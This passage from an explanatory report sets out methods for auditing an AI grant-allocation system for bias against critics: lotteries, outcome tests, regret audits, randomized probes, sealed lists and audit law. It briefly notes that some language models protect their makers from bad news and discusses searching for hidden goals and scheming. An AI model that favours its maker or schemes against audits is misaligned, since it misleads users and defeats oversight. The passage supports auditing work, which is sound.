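Lotteries do little to remove a bias that operates before the draw. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) examined a British environmental research scheme that funded the top-rated proposals outright and drew lots among those just below. White applicants won grants about 9 percentage points more often than others. Luck had narrowed the gap slightly, since an average draw would have left it at about 12 points. UKRI calculated that even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have reduced such gaps much. At the British Academy, the share of awards to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%, but their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so most of the change came from who applied.

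The UK government's Metascience Unit argues that the evidence is too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective funding tool. But they can still help an auditor learn the effects of grants, whether or not they improve the choice of winners.

Measuring the results takes years and many applicants. The British Academy's first three-year trial was too short to judge the research, because its grants last up to two years. In New Zealand, *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years after a lottery. Winners published 5% less than losers, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from 33% less to 39% more.

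The ministry would face the same problem with critics. Suppose it drew lots among the 1,000 applicants nearest the cut-off. About 50 would be critics, and 25 of them would win. An auditor could compare how many winners and losers were still suing or publishing studies five years later, but would be likely to detect a difference only if it were at least about 40 percentage points. Combining ten yearly lotteries, with different critics each time, would reduce that minimum to 13 points. The result would also mix two opposite effects, because a grant pays for lawyers but gives its holder a reason to keep quiet.

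Persistence is much easier to measure, since every organisation can take part. The ministry could randomly choose half of its 10,000 grants to raise by 5%, cut the rest by 5%, and then let the system set the next year's grants as usual. The two groups' average grants would start 10,000 apart. If the gap is 9,000 a year later, persistence is 90%. With the ministry's unexplained variation of 20,000, the estimate would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. The auditor would not need a list of critics, but would have to assume that critics respond to money as other organisations do. Charities near closure should be exempt from the cuts.

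### Do funded critics do better?

If a fund holds critics to a higher standard, the critics it funds should do better work than its other grant holders. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. Gary Becker introduced it to detect discrimination, and critics of banks have used it to argue that if minority borrowers repay more often, they must have faced stricter lending rules.

The test has a well-known flaw. Suppose a fund supports every project with at least a 50% chance of success, whoever proposes it:

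| Funded projects | Critics | Non-critics |
|---|---|---|
| 50 strong projects | 90% chance each | 70% chance each |
| 50 borderline projects | 55% chance each | 55% chance each |
| Average success rate | 72.5% | 62.5% |

Critics and non-critics faced the same standard, and their borderline projects, the ones a stricter standard would have excluded, were equally likely to succeed. But critics happened to have better strong projects, so funded critics succeed more often by ten points, and the test wrongly suggests that they faced a higher standard. If non-critics had the better strong projects, the test could miss bias in a fund that was biased.

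Statisticians call this infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that it made outcome tests misleading in a dataset of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. The paper's remedy is to estimate both the standard applied to each group and how risk is distributed within it. But the data alone can't determine both, so the result depends on the shape assumed for the distribution.

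A simpler repair combines two flawed tests. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) conclude that a group faces a higher standard only if it is approved less often and its approved members also do better. They prove that at least one comparison must be right if the group's share of applicants steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of success goes up, so the conclusion is correct when both agree. The steady trend held approximately in their data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. It can fail if one group's chances are easier to predict, as critics' might be if they leave a longer public record.

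The ministry's fund with a cut-off would fail the combined test if the auditor had enough data. Critics meet the cut-off 46% of the time and others 50%. Because a critic needs better expected results to meet it, funded critics would also outperform other grant holders, by about 650 on average if the forecasts were accurate.

The ministry could answer that critics cost 1,000 more to handle. If the auditor subtracts that cost from the critics' results, funded critics fall about 350 behind, and the evidence that they were held to a higher standard disappears. The audit's conclusion again depends on whether appeals are a legitimate reason to pay less.

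### What pricing audits can offer

Competition researchers have designed an audit for algorithms that cause harm without any agreement or plan. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) tests whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, and calls the missed profit calibrated regret. A seller that competes properly should soon have almost no calibrated regret, whatever its rivals do. One that keeps prices high in step with a rival has more, because it passes up profitable price cuts.

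In one of the paper's examples, a seller with costs of 0.10 can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. By the paper's formulas, it earns about 0.178 per customer. A cruder test would pass the seller because no single price would have earned it more than about 0.177. The calibrated test detects that the seller would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66.

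*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that regulators could use this standard to identify algorithms that learn to punish price cuts and those that raise prices through statistical mistakes. But *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that an algorithm can meet the standard if its prices would be competitive for a seller with higher costs, so regulators also have to work out which costs are plausible.

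A regret audit of the ministry would probably find nothing, because it measures the owner's losses and almost all of the harm falls on the critics. If the objective penalizes appeals, the system is already doing what the objective rewards, so its regret is zero. If the bias is a mistake, the regret is tiny. By the earlier estimate, underpaying 500 critics by 1% wastes about 2,600 a year out of 1 billion.

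The record-keeping would be more useful than the test. The pricing audit needs a log of each price, the resulting sales and the probability that the algorithm would have chosen each other price. An auditor can use these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. If a ministry's system varied its grants slightly at random and recorded the probabilities, an auditor could likewise estimate what other grants would have achieved.

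### Measuring a platform's power

The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own in prominent boxes. An auditor could test a grant system for similar favouritism with two versions of a probe. In the first, an institute publishes a critical study of the system's supplier, and in the second, it publishes one of a competing supplier. If the system treated the institute worse in the first version, that would suggest it protects its own supplier in particular, as some language models do when discussing bad news about their makers.

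The Google case also raised the question of how much a result's position on the page matters. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) answered it without Google's help. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. Where ads or shopping boxes also appeared, the loss reached 66%. The researchers call this kind of influence performative power. The term can describe what a platform could do to its users or, as with Google's update, the effect of something it has already done.

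The same design could show whether an allocation system decides grants in practice or only advises. The ministry could hide the system's recommendation in a random tenth of cases, or reverse the order in which officials see two near-tied applicants. If the officials' decisions barely change, they are using their own judgement. If they nearly always choose the applicant shown first, the system is deciding, even if the rules formally give humans control.

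### Why a search for a hidden goal may find nothing

AI safety researchers' methods for finding intent are suited to a system that represents its own survival. The ministry's system only forecasts patients and appeals and subtracts one from the other. A researcher who read every step would find a correct estimate of what an appeal costs, but nothing about the system's survival.

A clean result would therefore be evidence against scheming but very weak evidence about steering. Tools for examining a model's internals could still help if researchers used them to find, for example, which entries in a file raise the forecast of appeals. That could produce a list of proxies to alter in a replay.

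### Finding the critics without making a blacklist

Any audit that compares real grants requires a list of critics, which a ministry could misuse as Venezuelan officials misused the Maisanta list of petition signers.

Fictional applicants are the obvious way to begin, because the auditor invents the critics and so avoids the danger completely. The auditor should submit their applications to a copy of the system, since sending them to the real fund would waste staff time and could take money from real clinics. But fictional clinics have no past grants for a feedback loop to distort. An agent that searches the web may also notice that they don't exist.

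Organisations could instead tell the auditor in confidence that they are critics, but frightened ones might not. If only half of the 500 came forward, the smallest gap the auditor could reliably detect in one year's grants would rise from about 2,600 to 3,600. The volunteers might also be bolder or better funded than the critics who most need protection.

A third party could keep a sealed list of critics. For example, a national statistics office could compile the list from court records, petitions and published studies, obtain the grant data from the ministry, and publish only averages. UKRI, a British research funder, does something similar with applicants' ethnicity and disability status. It collects this information but doesn't show it to assessors, and it rounds the numbers it publishes so that readers can't identify anyone. It acknowledges that assessors may still guess from a name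 or CV.

Errors in the list of critics would hide part of the bias. If a fifth of the organisations on it were not critics, the measured gap would shrink by a fifth, and the auditor would need over 50% more data to detect it. Averages for small groups could also expose individual recipients, because in a town with one critic, the average for critics is that organisation's grant.

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, now addresses a related problem by letting providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that providers must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, limit re-use, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that organisations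 using AI systems may do the same, but only to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A list of individual critics might qualify as sensitive data because EU law protects information about political opinions and union membership. A list of charities mostly wouldn't, since data protection law covers people, not organizations. Charities would need protection from another law, or from a contract that forbids the statistics office to hand over the list. A government determined to get the list could change either, so it is safest for the auditor to delete the list as soon as the comparison is done.

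### What the auditor must be able to see

In many audits, outsiders can only send queries to a system and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little access. Auditors limited to queries can't examine parts of a system separately, and can easily miss behaviour that their queries don't trigger. The paper recommends access to the system's internals and to documents about how the developer built, trained and tested it.

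An auditor can run counterfactual probes on the ministry's system with queries alone, provided that they test the same version that awards the grants. The system's objective is more useful to the auditor than the model's internals. If the objective subtracts handling costs, the auditor can see in an afternoon how criticism might lower a grant, and then measure by how much. Replaying past decisions requires logs and old versions of the system in addition to queries, and outcome tests require data on grants and their results, along with a list of critics.

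Hartline and colleagues are sceptical about relying on source code, because reading it is slow, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. They are also wary of simulated tests, because Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests that they failed on the road. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that regulation determines how much an authority can see, and has to balance detection against firms' confidentiality. A ministry spending public money has a weaker claim to secrecy than a shop setting prices, though its software supplier may object to disclosure.

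An auditor who wants to know whether several funders lean the same way needs access to the records of all of them. Each fund's records look the same whether or not it shares a score with the others, and only a comparison shows how many applicants were refused by every fund. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pricing, where tests of one firm's data can miss a dependence between firms that a comparison of pairs would show. Getting the records may be the hardest part. Reid and colleagues warn that when organisations' AI agents interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. An auditor hired by the ministry can't demand a foundation's files, so a parliament or court might have to grant that power.

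### Who pays the auditor

Suppose a research institute audits the ministry's system and gets a fifth of its income from the ministry's fund. If it publishes a study of the system's errors, it becomes a critic, and the bias against critics that it found could affect its own next grant. It might soften the study, or have less money for the next one.

Parliament could give the work to a public audit office with its own budget. That budget should not pass through an AI system that the office audits. If an AI agent made the first check of the office's spending requests, as in the Russian pilot, the office would have the same conflict of interest as the institute.

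AI companies have recently given some outside assessors unusual access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and compares them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

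This is a good model for access but a weaker one for independence, because the companies choose the assessors and set the terms. It would also miss some of the steering. Assessors inside an AI company could test whether its model gives lower scores to people who doubt AI, a bias that every customer would inherit, but they would not see that a ministry had told the model to subtract the cost of appeals.

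### Audit duties in December 2026

No EU or US law seems to require the audit this ministry needs. The EU's AI Act classifies many allocation systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. The rules for these uses apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management.

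Even in 2028, these rules might not cover the ministry's fund, because the relevant categories concern decisions about people and the fund's applicants are organisations. The Act also lets most providers of such systems assess themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, but the companies pay for their own audits, and the law doesn't cover a ministry's grants.

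American audit requirements are even narrower. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit. The audit compares candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every critic of AI could pass. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). That law covers companies that build the most advanced models, but not agencies that use those models to allocate money.

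A ministry can still commission an audit voluntarily, or include the right to one in its contract with the supplier. The best time to demand logs and archived models is during contract negotiations, because the supplier has less reason to agree once the ministry depends on its system.

### A test for each link

| Link | Most useful test | What the auditor needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
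| Criticism lowers an allocation | Counterfactual probes, then replays of critics' real files | The current system, its objective, logs and old versions | Proxies that nobody thought to alter |
| The data fail to correct this | Lottery grants for some applicants the system would reject, with the combined outcome test | Several years of results and a sealed list of critics | Benefits of criticism that the results don't count |
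| Separate systems lean the same way | The same fictional applicants submitted to every funder, and a comparison of whom each refuses | Access to several funders at once | Bias that spreads through shared data on real clinics |
| Small shortfalls add up | Small random changes to all grants, followed for several years | The ministry's consent and its later grants | Critics who respond differently from other organisations |
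| Weakened critics can no longer change the system | A comparison of critics who narrowly won and lost lotteries, and a record of how quickly the ministry corrects proven errors | Many years, many critics and records of lawsuits and studies | Whether auditors, rivals or voters would step in |
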